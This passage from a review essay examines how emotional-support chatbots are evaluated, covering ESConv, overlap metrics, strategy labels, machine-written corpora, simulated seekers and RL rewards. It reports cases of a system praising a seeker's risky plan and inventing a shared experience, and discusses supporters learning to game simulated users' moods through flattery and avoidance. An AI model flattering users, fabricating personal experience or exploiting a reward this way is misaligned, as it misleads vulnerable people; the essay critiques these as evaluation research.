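We can learn little about emotional support in particular from these results. The software assigned topics at random from a list that ranged from debt and breakups to cooking and television, so many participants probably had no distress to relieve. The study had only eleven participants and, again, no comparison group, and it used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The grouping also makes relief hard to see, because a positive shift requires a rise in positive feelings, and PANAS doesn't include "calm" among them. Someone who became much less upset but no more enthusiastic wouldn't qualify.

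AttuneBench scores models on predicting people's mood rather than improving it, so a model can earn credit for correctly predicting that a conversation upset someone. The models were worse at tracking emotions during a conversation when mood became more negative, averaging 0.195 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.286 when mood became more positive.

*EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,478 real conversations between volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service, and grieving Black texters. A language model labelled the emotion in each message. By these labels, 91% of the conversations began negative and 71% ended positive.

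The figure for endings probably overstates how much texters recovered. "Gratitude" counts as a positive emotion, so a texter who types "thank you so much" out of politeness may seem to have recovered. The researchers also found their texters through an optional survey after the conversation, which people who had a bad experience may be less likely to fill in. Gong and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish clinical recovery.

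They also compared texters' distress just before and after each kind of volunteer message. Distress tended to fall after suggestions and reassurance, and to rise slightly after questions and restatements. A question often invites someone to say more about a painful subject, so they don't conclude that volunteers should ask less. But if developers reward a system for lowering distress with every message, it could learn to stop asking questions.

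The final rating also depends on when the chat ends. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* applies similar labels to ESConv and finds that, after a seeker's first clearly positive message, only about half of their later messages are positive. A rating five minutes earlier or later might therefore have been quite different. By these labels, 67% of ESConv chats end positive, and the study uses ESConv as its standard for how people recover. That standard somewhat overstates recovery, because ESConv's filter favoured chats in which people felt better. The share of positive endings is even higher in some synthetic corpora. It is 88% in PsyChain, which several language models wrote together.

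### The friend who drinks

In Liu and colleagues' example chat, the seeker with the alcoholic friend starts with a sadness rating of 5 out of 5. After the system praises the plan to cut off contact, the seeker writes, "It was so nice to chat with you, I feel better now."

This chat was effective support if the test is whether the seeker felt better, but it does much worse if the test is whether the supporter identified the problem, comforted the seeker and made suggestions. The system offers comfort but misses the seeker's own part in the drinking. It also makes no suggestions when the seeker asks for "a way to make him stop drinking", and the seeker is the one who comes up with the idea of cutting off contact.

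The seeker's relief may well be real. They had complained to a patient listener, a tiring decision seemed settled, and someone else had apparently been through the same thing. But the shared experience was invented, and the system had far too little information about the friendship to judge the plan.

Cutting off contact may still be the right decision, since the seeker is exhausted and isn't obliged to buy the friend's beer every day. But the friend may lose the only person trying to help, and someone who drinks around the clock can become dangerously ill if the alcohol suddenly stops. A supporter who raised these risks might have made the seeker feel worse that evening but prevented serious harm. The seeker's mood at the end of the chat doesn't reflect what later happens to the friend or whether the seeker will regret the decision.

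### Relief and recovery

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) distinguishes relief, which means feeling better for a while, from recovery, which means that the event itself has become less upsetting. It argues that comfort brings relief, but that the distress returns within hours if the person still sees the event the same way.

To test this, they showed 89 people an upsetting film and had each talk about it with a friend or relative. The researchers had told some listeners to be warm and others to be neutral. They had also told some to offer a more positive view of the film and others to give no opinion. Two days later, the viewers saw the film again.

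People with a warm listener felt closer to that person and less lonely, and thought they felt better. But they recovered emotionally only if the listener had offered a new way of looking at the film. Warmth didn't prevent this, since some listeners provided both.

Nils and Rimé also argue that people easily mistake relief for recovery. If so, asking seekers whether they feel better can't show whether they have recovered or only feel relieved. They describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. After an upsetting film, people who talked to someone who challenged their view of it recovered better than people who didn't talk at all. People who talked to someone supportive recovered no better than those who didn't talk. This makes the lack of challenges in ESConv look like a more serious problem.

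But a film is much easier to reframe than a divorce, and the evidence is mixed. *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation*, a small study, found that reframing had only a limited effect on mood straight after a short conversation, and suggests the conversations may have been too short. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a review, describes an experiment in which people told someone else about an unpleasant memory. If the listener responded, the memory became less intense immediately and a week later. Telling the story aloud in private had no such effect. So the benefit of talking to someone can last, though the listeners' comments may have included some reframing.

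A developer who judges replies by immediate reactions may remove the ones that help people recover. *ESC-Skills* extracts support skills from recorded chats and discards those with low effectiveness rates. One discarded skill, reframing for highly defensive seekers, had a rate of 47.6% and is listed as increasing agitation. Discarding it may be right, because some people are too defensive to listen, but others may be agitated because they have started to reconsider.

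### When relief is enough

Relief is still a reasonable thing to want, even if it lasts only a few hours and the problem remains. Someone who is panicking at 3 a.m. may need to calm down before they can think about anything else. After a death there may be nothing to solve, and Cutrona and Russell recommend comfort for this kind of problem in their theory.

Relief also has an advantage over the criteria in the counselling schemes because the seeker can judge it. If people regularly leave the chat feeling worse, the supporter should at least have to explain why, even if their technique is perfect.

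How much relief should count depends on what the seeker wanted. After each conversation, Lubrano and colleagues asked participants to choose up to two aims they had had for it, from a list that included venting, calming down, sorting out their feelings and making a decision. A lower rating at the end is a fair test for someone who wanted to calm down, but if someone was deciding whether to drop a friend, researchers would also need to ask whether the chat had helped them think it through. ESConv's pre-chat survey covered the seeker's problem and emotion, but not what they wanted from the supporter.

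Automated versions of the test can be even cruder, and some benchmarks only track the mood of a simulated seeker. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, a language model reads a chat based on ESConv and decides whether the "patient" feels worse, the same or better, or whether their issue "has been solved". A chat in which a widow says she finally feels able to sleep would probably get the second-best verdict, "No, but the Patient feels better", because her husband's death is not a problem that can be solved.

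## Support as resemblance to earlier supporters

Asking seekers how they feel takes time and money, and researchers have to do it again for every new system. A cheaper test is to take a conversation from a corpus, stop it just before the supporter replies, and check how closely the system's reply matches the recorded one. This is reasonable up to a point, because the recorded reply was a person's attempt to help. But the test rewards imitation, so a better reply can score poorly because it differs from the recorded one.

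### How a good reply can score zero

Researchers mostly use three measures. Perplexity shows how badly the system predicts the recorded words, and a perplexity of 16 means it was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. BLEU-2 combines the share of the system's words (p₁) and two-word phrases (p₂) that also appear in the reference reply, with a penalty (BP) if the system's reply is shorter:

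BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both replies, and adjusts for their length.

Suppose a seeker writes, "I got turned down again. That's five jobs this month." In the dataset, the supporter answered, "I'm sorry to hear that. Have you tried asking them for feedback?" A system replies, "Five in one month would wear anybody down. Which one hurt most?" This is a good reply, but it shares no words with the supporter's answer, so it scores 0 on BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L.

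A second system replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. Have you tried asking them for pity?" Every word except the insulting "pity" matches the reference. That is 11 of 12 words and 10 of 11 two-word phrases, so the reply's BLEU-2 is √(11/12 × 10/11) = 0.91. Its ROUGE-L is 0.92.

ESConv has one reference reply for each point in a conversation, and some of those replies weren't very good. In 4% of their ratings during the chats, seekers called the supporter's latest messages bad or very bad. A system scores lower if its replies differ from those messages.

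The ESConv paper gave early evidence that these measures can disagree with people's preferences. When Liu and colleagues taught BlenderBot to predict a strategy before replying, its BLEU-2 fell slightly, from 5.45 to 5.35 out of 100, and its ROUGE-L barely changed. With another small chatbot, DialoGPT, both scores fell. Yet people preferred the version of BlenderBot that predicted strategies, by 51 to 34. Liu and colleagues explain that a system that picks a different strategy from the recorded supporter will also use very different words. Even when they gave BlenderBot the recorded strategy, its BLEU-2 rose only to 6.31.

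This result shows that overlap scores can fail to reflect a difference that people notice. The drop in BLEU-2 is tiny and the preference isn't conclusive, so there isn't enough evidence to say that overlap scores rank the worse system higher.

### One correct move at each turn

Strategy accuracy measures how often the system chooses the same strategy as the recorded supporter, regardless of wording, so "Which one hurt most?" would match any other question. But it still assumes that each point in a conversation has one correct strategy. After a fifth rejection, a supporter could sensibly ask a question, reflect the seeker's disappointment or offer reassurance, but the metric would count two of these as errors.

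In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models choose among ESConv's eight strategies. They used macro F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong uses of each strategy and weights all eight equally. ChatGPT scored 13.5 out of 100, while random guessing would have scored about 12.

This could mean that ChatGPT was very bad at choosing strategies. But Kang and colleagues trained four models specifically to predict the next strategy, and the best scored only 21.9. These models may have been too weak, or the conversation may not determine what the supporter does next. If several moves are reasonable, even an excellent supporter can't reliably guess which one a particular crowdworker made.

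The measure also penalises systems that are honest about not having been through the same thing as the user. Self-disclosure accounts for 17.2% of the recorded strategies in the test, second only to affirmation and reassurance, and a system that never claims such experience will score zero for that strategy.

### Do models overuse some strategies?

Kang and colleagues also measured whether models favour some strategies over others. They treat each disagreement between the model and the recorded supporter as a match between two strategies. If the model offers reassurance where the supporter asked a question, reassurance beats questions. A standard formula for ranking players, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the results into a preference pᵢ for each strategy, scaled so that the average is 1. Preference bias is the spread of these values:

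B = √(Σ(pᵢ − 1)² / 8)

B is 0 if the model favours no strategy and about 2.65 if it always picks the same one. ChatGPT scored 1.38, and LLaMA 2, an open model given two examples first, scored 0.47. GPT-4 chose strategies more accurately than the other models, but it rarely picked exploration strategies and did worse in the exploration stage.

A system that reassures people before it knows what is wrong may repeatedly miss the seeker's problem. When ChatGPT criticised and revised its own replies, its bias rose to 1.53. When a separate trained model told it which strategy to use, its bias fell to 0.36, and the share of replies that annotators rated below 3 out of 5 fell from 16.7% to 8.0%. That share was 3.8% when ChatGPT used the recorded strategy.

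Kang and colleagues conclude that reducing the bias makes a better supporter. But in their own comparison, annotators preferred ChatGPT's self-revised replies to its original ones by 50.5% to 24.5%, even though the revised replies had more bias, lower strategy accuracy and less overlap with the reference. Annotators preferred replies written with outside strategy advice by a wider margin, 61.1% to 25.0%, so strategy probably matters, but self-revision improved something the strategy measures did not capture.

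### Several strategies in one reply

Part of the apparent bias may come from the test. ESConv's supporters could use several strategies in a row before the seeker answered. In one chat, a supporter tells a student whose school has closed that this is "really upsetting and stressful", then adds in a second message that they would have been frustrated too. The first message is labelled affirmation and the second self-disclosure.

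*Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,525 of 13,767 supporter turns in ESConv (18%) used more than one strategy, and one used seven. Earlier tests split these turns into separate messages, so the system sometimes had to continue a supporter's turn without being told that it was unfinished. If the system asked a question where the supporter had gone on to share a personal experience, it was marked wrong.

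Bai and colleagues had systems produce the whole turn, using any number of strategies. Six raters with a background in psychology then scored replies to 25 conversations on a scale from 1 to 7. The three trained systems in the table are versions of BlenderBot that handle strategies differently.

| Who wrote the reply | Same strategies in the same order as the recorded supporter | BLEU-2 | Overall rating |
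|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system that plans each message in turn | 19% | 5.25 | 3.80 |
| Trained system that picks a whole sequence of strategies | 11% | 9.67 | 4.12 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5.80 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 4% | 3.88 | 5.60 |
| Trained system that predicts a strategy with every word | 2% | 10.39 | 4.44 |
| Recorded supporters | – | – | 4.42 |

The system that best matched the supporters' strategies got the lowest rating, and the one whose words overlapped least with theirs got the highest. The ratings of the three trained systems and the recorded supporters are too close to separate statistically, but both large language models were rated significantly higher than all of them.

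When the language models could combine strategies, they also asked questions and made suggestions often, and no single strategy dominated. They still favoured some strategies, but they didn't have to choose between reassuring someone and asking a question.

The ratings probably exaggerate how much better the language models are. The raters said they favoured long, comprehensive replies. The language models wrote about 50 words at a time, while ESConv's messages average about 20. A short message is normal in a live chat, where the supporter can say more a minute later, but it may look thin when a rater sees it alone. Bai and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that their raters weren't trained counsellors.

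### From a crowdworker tutorial to machine-written corpora

Language models wrote all five of the corpora below, using ESConv's conversations, strategies or stages.

| Corpus | Dialogues | Who wrote the dialogues | What they started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugESC | 65,000 | GPT-J, an early open language model | Training on ESConv, then situations from EmpatheticDialogues |
| ExTES | 11,177 | ChatGPT | Strategy definitions and an example from ESConv |
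| ServeForEmo | 3,743 | GPT-4o as seeker and supporter, with LLaMA choosing the strategy | Strategies such as affirmation and self-disclosure |
| SSConv | 3,229 | GPT-4 | 50 ESConv conversations and questions from a Chinese advice site |
| HCoT-Corpus | 22,341 | GPT-4o | ESConv's three stages and questions from the same site |

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *SocialSim*, describe how they made SSConv:

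1. They took questions from PsyQA, a dataset of posts from the advice site, and removed short posts and topics such as suicide. GPT-4 translated the rest into English.
2. GPT-4 turned each post into a profile of the seeker, including age, job, personality and goals. It guessed some missing details, and the researchers reviewed the results.
3. The researchers chose 50 ESConv conversations as examples. They added a profile of each seeker and the reasoning behind each of the supporter's messages.
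4. GPT-4 received one example and one new profile, and wrote both sides of a conversation.
5. The researchers inspected the results by hand.

Before each supporter message, GPT-4 had to describe the seeker's situation, what the seeker was thinking and what they might do, then choose a strategy. In one dialogue, a parent is overwhelmed by their children's fighting. GPT-4 notes that the parent wants advice, selects "Exploration#Question" and asks what is happening between the children. The prompt defines a good supporter as someone who thinks carefully about the seeker and then picks a strategy from ESConv's list.

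To check quality, 30 trained workers rated samples from several corpora. SSConv averaged 2.79 out of 3 for helpfulness, ahead of ExTES at 2.50, ESConv at 2.16 and AugESC at 1.46. Chen and colleagues define helpfulness as relieving the seeker's distress. But GPT-4 generated both the support and the seeker's reactions, so it determined how much the support helped. The researchers also note that SSConv's strategies follow nearly the same pattern as those of "real supporters" in ESConv. This is unsurprising because GPT-4 had ESConv conversations to copy.

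Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus*, used a similar method in Chinese. They collected more than 20,000 recent questions and answers from the site. They then gave GPT-4o each question and told it to write a conversation of 10 to 20 turns that moves through exploration, comfort and action, with a strategy label on every supporter message. The prompt required a professional tone and banned online hugs, although the definition of reassurance included the example "Let me give you a warm hug!" Software then removed dialogues in which either side wrote twice in a row, so a supporter could no longer send two consecutive messages with different strategies, as ESConv's supporters often did.

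When Du and colleagues trained a chatbot on the corpus, they told it to be "an experienced psychological expert" who uses the three stages, shows empathy, asks careful questions and ultimately guides clients to solutions. Three people with backgrounds in psychology or related fields examined 200 dialogues and found that 90% of the strategy labels fitted the messages. This shows that GPT-4o could follow the labels, but it does not show that its advice was good.

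The labels produced a supporter who rarely asks questions. Du and colleagues took six of them from PsyQA, where people answer a post once and have little reason to ask anything, so there is no label for questions. They also generated dialogues with the three stages but without the labels. GPT-5.2 scored those dialogues 7.52 out of 10 for gathering information, and the labelled ones 2.27.

The labelled dialogues still got the higher total across seven skills, 37.34 to 35.82, but without self-disclosure the unlabelled dialogues score higher, 35.80 to 33.80. Human raters also favoured the labelled dialogues, but leaving out self-disclosure shrinks the lead from 4.27 points to 0.60. Du and colleagues call the self-disclosure result a breakthrough in "human-like interaction". But GPT-4o has no personal experiences to disclose, and the ten most common strategy sequences in the corpus all include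 self-disclosure.

Du and colleagues also attribute the stages of exploration, comfort and action to Hill, although the comfort stage comes from Liu and colleagues' 2021 adaptation. That adaptation was a compromise made for crowdworkers, but five years later Du and colleagues treat it as the theory that an "experienced psychological expert" should follow.

Real people wrote the advice-site questions, but they never saw the conversations that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote for them. In ServeForEmo, a model wrote the seeker's problem too. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* uses ServeForEmo and ESConv to train a phone app for students, so the app learned partly from conversations in which one language model comforts another. Du and colleagues are more cautious with their corpus, prohibiting its use in counselling for real users and saying that licensed therapists need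 to check it first.

### What shared labels are good for

A common set of labels does make systems easier to control. A developer can require a question before the first suggestion, or ban self-disclosure, and then check whether the system complies. Kang and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced far fewer bad replies when given a suitable strategy, which suggests that this kind of control can prevent them. Without labels, it is also hard to say how two supporters differ beyond one seeming warmer or more helpful.

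Labels are less useful for comparing systems when each corpus uses a different set. ESConv has eight, ExTES has sixteen, and HCoT-Corpus has six plus a category for everything else. Even if the labels were identical, researchers could use them to tell whether one system asks more questions than another, but not whether it should.

Overlap scores have a more limited use as a quick, repeatable check on whether training has worked at all. Du and colleagues' chatbot scored 37.43 on BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, compared with 12.43 before training. It had clearly learned to write like the corpus. But GPT-4o wrote the reference replies, so the score measures resemblance to another model.

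### Moving away from the recorded reply

Researchers have known about these problems for years but still use the older measures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that overlap doesn't fully capture how good a system is, and also had people talk to their systems. Du and colleagues still report BLEU and ROUGE in 2026, alongside ratings by language models.

Some recent work relies on the recorded strategies even more directly. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses strategy accuracy as part of a training reward. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) argues that instructions and whole-conversation signals give a system too little guidance on how its strategy should change from one message to the next. This concern is fair because a low score for a 20-message chat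 doesn't show where the chat went wrong.

Other researchers have dropped the reference reply altogether. In an early example, *ESC-Eval*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score conversations and report that it scored them much better than GPT-4 did. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* still uses ESConv and ExTES as benchmarks, but GPT-4o plays the seeker and judges whether the support succeeded. The system is scored on its success rate and the number of turns it needs, so it can do well with replies unlike any a crowdworker wrote.

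This removes the need to imitate an earlier supporter, but makes the result depend on which model plays the seeker. The paper compares four ways of running the same language model on Sentient Eval. One of them, MetaMind, came second with 70.2 points when DeepSeek-V3 played the seeker, but last with 49.0 when Claude did, slightly below a simple instruction to act as a psychotherapist.

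## Who the distressed person is assumed to be

Every corpus, and every model that plays a seeker, assumes a certain kind of person who asks for support. ESConv's seekers were crowdworkers paid to describe a problem to a stranger. Before the chat, they picked one emotion and one of five problem categories (ongoing depression, a job crisis, a breakup, problems with friends, and academic pressure). In 75.2% of the chats, the problem was current.

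Many people would struggle to fill in that form. It has no category for a man whose mother is dying, and a woman who has lost her job, owes rent and is arguing with her sister has to choose one problem. ESConv's filter was also less likely to keep anyone who answered "dunno" to every question or left as upset as they arrived. Most of the people left in the dataset can name their problem, explain it clearly and accept help within about 23 minutes.

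Simulated seekers are often easier still. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, had four earlier simulators chat with GPT-5-mini, then used software to score the seekers' wording from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The simulators' averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. Polite thanks probably inflate these scores, but they are still oddly positive for people in distress.

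### How a simulated seeker works

For ESC-Eval, Zhao and colleagues collected 2,801 role cards from seven existing datasets. They trained a model called ESC-Role to play the people on the cards, and used it instead of GPT-4 because it behaved more like a confused person. ESC-Role then talked to 14 systems, and human annotators rated the conversations. Systems built for emotional support did better than general assistants such as ChatGPT, but worse than people.

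Newer simulators also keep track of what the character privately thinks. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoHarbor*, do this in four steps:

1. A profile card gives the character's age, job, personality, habits, problem and goal. There are 100 cards, which started as questionnaires from real people and which language models then refined and expanded.
2. After each reply from the supporter, GPT-4o writes down how the character interprets it, how they feel and what they want next. The supporter never sees these notes.
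3. GPT-4o uses the notes to write the character's next message.
4. The chat ends after 15 turns or when the character leaves. Another model, Qwen3-235B, then reads the chat and the private notes, and scores the supporter from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as empathy, mood improvement and problem resolution. The supporter's total is the average.

The card matters because the same reply can affect two people differently. Ye and colleagues imagine telling two people who have given a bad presentation not to be too hard on themselves. One might be encouraged, while the other, a perfectionist, might feel the supporter doesn't take their standards seriously.

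Some benchmarks also put a number on the character's emotion after every turn. Tan, Xiong and colleagues, in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, average these numbers over a conversation of T turns:

Baseline Emotional Level = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

Here sₜ is the character's estimated emotion after turn t, and a higher number is more positive. The benchmark has 328 situations and 1,152 upsetting events that can interrupt a conversation. For example, a character who regrets their life choices might go to a family gathering and be compared with more successful peers. The supporter has to work out from the character's next message that something has happened.

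This makes the test more realistic than a chat in which mood only improves. But because the score is an average, every sad turn counts against the supporter. A supporter who lets a widow talk about her husband for ten sad messages will score lower than one who quickly moves her to a happier subject.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) instead makes characters open up only if the supporter responds well. Each character has a hidden list of things to reveal, from superficial facts to their deepest fear, and rules for what unlocks each one. One character is getting married next year and is terrified. If the supporter says that marriage may feel like giving up her own say, she admits that she is afraid of losing control of her life. If the supporter calls her "sweetheart" and says the couple will be so happy, she answers "mm." and closes up, because she hates being told that she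 is overthinking it.

This catches warm replies that miss the point, which would score well on many empathy ratings. But the rule that an AI earns disclosure by showing understanding is an assumption about people. Some people tell a chatbot everything in the first message, and others never do, however well it responds. Liu, Chai and colleagues trained their simulator partly on real conversations with AI systems, but only 2.28% of the turns contained deep disclosure that the AI had earned, so they had to generate many more examples artificially.

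### Does a simulated mood match a real one?

Ye and colleagues provide some of the more direct evidence. They had fifty people each discuss a personal problem with up to five chatbots and rate the conversations, 183 of which were usable. They then used language models to predict the ratings. The table shows how well Qwen3-235B's scores correlated with the participants' own, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

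| What the model could see | Mood improvement | Problem resolution | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| The conversation and the person's profile | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Both, plus a model's guesses at their thoughts and feelings | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Knowing who the person is clearly helps, but even a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. The model also had real people's finished conversations to read, with all the clues in their replies. The study shows that a model can partly predict how someone will rate such a conversation, but not that a simulated seeker would have said the same things or felt the same way after each message.

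The participants also resembled the seeker that the corpora assume. Ye and colleagues chose them from more than 600 applicants, requiring each to have a clearly defined problem, a stable psychological condition and experience with language models. A simulator that predicts these people fairly well may do worse with someone who is confused, very unwell or suspicious of chatbots.

The choice of judge is another reason to doubt the results. Qwen3-235B scored all 20 systems in the benchmark, including itself, and came first with 4.13, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 4.12. Ye and colleagues suggest that it benefited from its training in Chinese, the main language of the benchmark. Its scores may also be biased toward its own style.

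### Training a supporter on simulated feelings

A simulated user's mood is an attractive training reward because it is easy to obtain after every chat. In reinforcement learning, a supporter model writes several replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The RLVER method bases these scores on the simulated user's emotions.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a model trained with RLVER on three benchmarks. SentientBench uses chats with simulated users whose emotions change. EQBench3 tests models through role-play and conversation analysis. EMPA measures how well support suits a particular character over a whole conversation. The table shows the scores three LLM judges gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after RLVER training.

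| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | 9 → 47 | 8 → 53 | 32 → 65 |
| EQBench3 | 43 → 44 | 43 → 44 | 32 → 32 |
| EMPA | 15 → 26 | 16 → 15 | 23 → 19 |

The model improved very much on the benchmark most similar to its training and hardly at all on EQBench3. On EMPA, one judge scored it higher than before and the other two scored it slightly lower. One would expect these results if the model had mostly learned to please a certain kind of simulated user.

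A comparison with human judgement supports the same conclusion. MICA, another training method, outscored RLVER by 79 to 47 on SentientBench's measure of simulated emotion, with DeepSeek as the judge. But when 15 annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose the best of three replies, they picked MICA's 23.9% of the time and RLVER's 24.6%. MICA is designed for long conversations, so judging single replies may understate its quality.

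Language models tend to play agreeable people, so a supporter might learn to exploit a simulated seeker by praising whatever the seeker plans to do, promising that things will improve or avoiding painful subjects. When the ESConv system called dropping an alcoholic friend "a great idea", the seeker immediately replied "I feel better now", and a reward based on the seeker's mood would encourage more such praise. Huang and colleagues don't test for such exploits, but they warn that their training method could make a system more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

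Their method replaces the emotion reward with a rubric that a model rewrites at every turn. The rubric has three parts: understanding the seeker's situation (U), validating their feelings (F) and helping them move forward (M). Each part gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. If s is the reply's average score on the criteria for that part, the reward is:

r = w_U × s_U + w_F × s_F + w_M × s_M

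Suppose someone is blaming themselves for a breakup, and the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A reply that scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 gets a total of 0.1 + 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.72. If the person then asks what to say to their ex, the third weight should rise, and the same kind of reply will get a lower total.

With this reward, the RLVER version scored between 91 and 99 on SentientBench and improved on the other two benchmarks, and annotators chose it 51.5% of the time. That is good evidence that a reward should change with what the seeker needs. But the system's EMPA score was 96 with one judge and 38 with another, so it is hard to say how good it is. The model that writes the rubrics also learned partly from ESConv's conversations and strategy labels, so some of that corpus's assumptions are probably still in the reward.

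### Seekers who resist, say little or get worse

Two stress tests from 2026 replace cooperative seekers with more difficult ones. Heo and colleagues started with 11,066 support conversations from large Reddit forums and kept the rude and very short messages that other datasets remove. They described each seeker by nine features, including how much they resist help, how much they reveal, how they cope, how long their messages are and whether they swear. They trained a simulator to play a seeker with any combination of these features.

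Seven supporter models each talked to 300 of these Reddit-based characters and to characters from four older simulators. GPT-4o-mini rated the conversations from 1 to 5. Fluency and consistency scores were nearly the same across simulators, but support scores were lower with the Reddit-based characters, and the models ranked differently. With ESC-Judge's characters, GPT-5-mini scored 4.07 for its suggestions and a small Llama 3 model scored 4.00. With the Reddit-based characters, GPT-5-mini fell to 2.82 and the Llama model to 3.30.

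In the worst conversations, the supporters kept apologising to seekers who resisted them and kept questioning seekers who said little. Both habits are easy to miss when a seeker cooperates by accepting the first apology and answering the first question.

An LLM judge might give low marks simply because the seeker sounds unhappy, so two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the conversations. They also scored the supporters lower with the Reddit-based seekers, and their scores dropped more than the LLM judge's on four of the five support skills. The drop is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the LLM judge. But the rating system may still be unfair to some supporters, since it gives points for suggestions even when the seeker has made clear they don't want any.

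The simulator is an improvement, but it doesn't fully control its characters. When Heo and colleagues checked whether the characters showed the level of resistance specified in their profiles, the simulator scored 0.43 out of 1, the best of the eight methods they tried. Its seekers are still people who posted about their problem in public and kept replying, because the team removed conversations with fewer than five turns.

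In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced counsellors to play the kind of client they find difficult. Each counsellor talked to three Chinese-language systems, rated them and gave an interview. The counsellors described people who barely respond, reject help, hide the main problem, have unstable emotions or think in absolutes. They also described signs of serious risk, which the team left out of its simulator.

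The team then built a simulator with these traits and tested 17 systems on 50 cases, once with an ordinary simulated seeker and once with a difficult one. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Empathy: ordinary → difficult | Mood improvement: ordinary → difficult |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 → 3.12 | 4.88 → 1.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.00 → 2.76 | 4.98 → 1.38 |
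| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.00 → 2.28 | 4.76 → 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 4.28 → 2.06 | 3.42 → 1.08 |
| SoulChat2.0, built for emotional support | 4.44 → 2.04 | 3.24 → 1.02 |

Developers have since released newer models, but the results are still useful. With ordinary seekers, several systems got full marks for empathy, so their scores didn't distinguish them. With difficult seekers, GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. Large general-purpose models also beat the specialised systems, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found in 2024. General models have improved a lot since then, and Yang and colleagues suspect that specialised ones have learned to expect cooperative seekers.

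The mood scores are harder to trust, because the simulator's design partly guarantees low scores. On each turn, there is a 30% chance that the seeker's emotion has to get worse, whatever the supporter has just written. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one such drop is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The model is also instructed to blame the drop on the supporter's latest reply, for example by feeling misunderstood or dismissed. When the team tested SoulChat2.0 on seekers whose only difficult trait was unstable emotions, its mood score fell from 3.24 to 1.10, almost as low as with all the traits together.

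The counsellors gave higher ratings for mood improvement, averaging 2.4 across the eight systems they tried, compared with 1.03 for the same systems with the simulated difficult seeker. The two sets of ratings also ranked the systems in almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.09. Yang and colleagues explain that the LLM judge gave nearly every system the lowest possible score, so there was almost no variation to correlate. Cooperative seekers do seem to make support systems look better than they are, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

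Difficult seekers may be more useful for training. The team had GPT-5.4 talk to both kinds of seeker, then trained one version of a small model on a mixture of the conversations and another on only those with ordinary seekers. The version trained on the mixture did better with difficult seekers, scoring 2.62 instead of 2.14 for adapting its strategy, and just as well with ordinary ones.

### Comfort or practical help

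A seeker who seems resistant may be getting the wrong kind of help. In one of Yang and colleagues' test cases, a husband is caught between his mother and his wife, who keep arguing about how to look after the baby. GPT-4o tells him to listen to both of them and show that he cares. He answers that this is no use and that he needs to know what to do. GPT-4o suggests listening again. When he says he already listens to them every day, it suggests a family counsellor.

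GPT-5.4 also starts badly, by asking what he finds most exhausting, and he asks how that question helps. It admits he has a point and instead suggests talking to each woman separately and limiting the argument to one or two specific things, such as feeding and sleep. It also gives him sentences to use with each of them. When he says his mother will still accuse him of taking his wife's side, it advises him to stop trying to persuade her and just tell her what the couple has decided.

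Cutrona and Russell's theory of optimal matching explains why this works better. Practical help suits the part of the problem the husband can change, which is what he says to his mother, while comfort is more useful for dealing with her temper, which he can't change. Near the end, when he says that nothing will work, GPT-5.4 stops suggesting what to say and asks which part is hardest to bear. He remains pessimistic, but the supporter has at least responded to what he asked for.

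On another evening, the same man might only want to complain, and a list of things to say to his mother would irritate him. We can't judge which reply is better unless the benchmark specifies what the seeker wants. EmoHarbor puts a goal on each profile card, so its judge can mark a supporter down for reassuring someone who asked for advice. CompanionBench addresses the opposite mistake by giving credit for staying with someone's uncertainty without rushing to fix it. A system trained to score well on only one of these benchmarks would likely fail the man on evenings when he wanted the other kind of support.

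Practical help can also matter more than anything a supporter says about feelings. A tenant who faces eviction on Friday may welcome sympathy, but needs to know whether the notice is valid and who can help before then. Simulated seekers are poorly suited to testing practical help because they never call the number a supporter gives them, so their mood may improve even if the number is wrong.

### Seekers in different cultures

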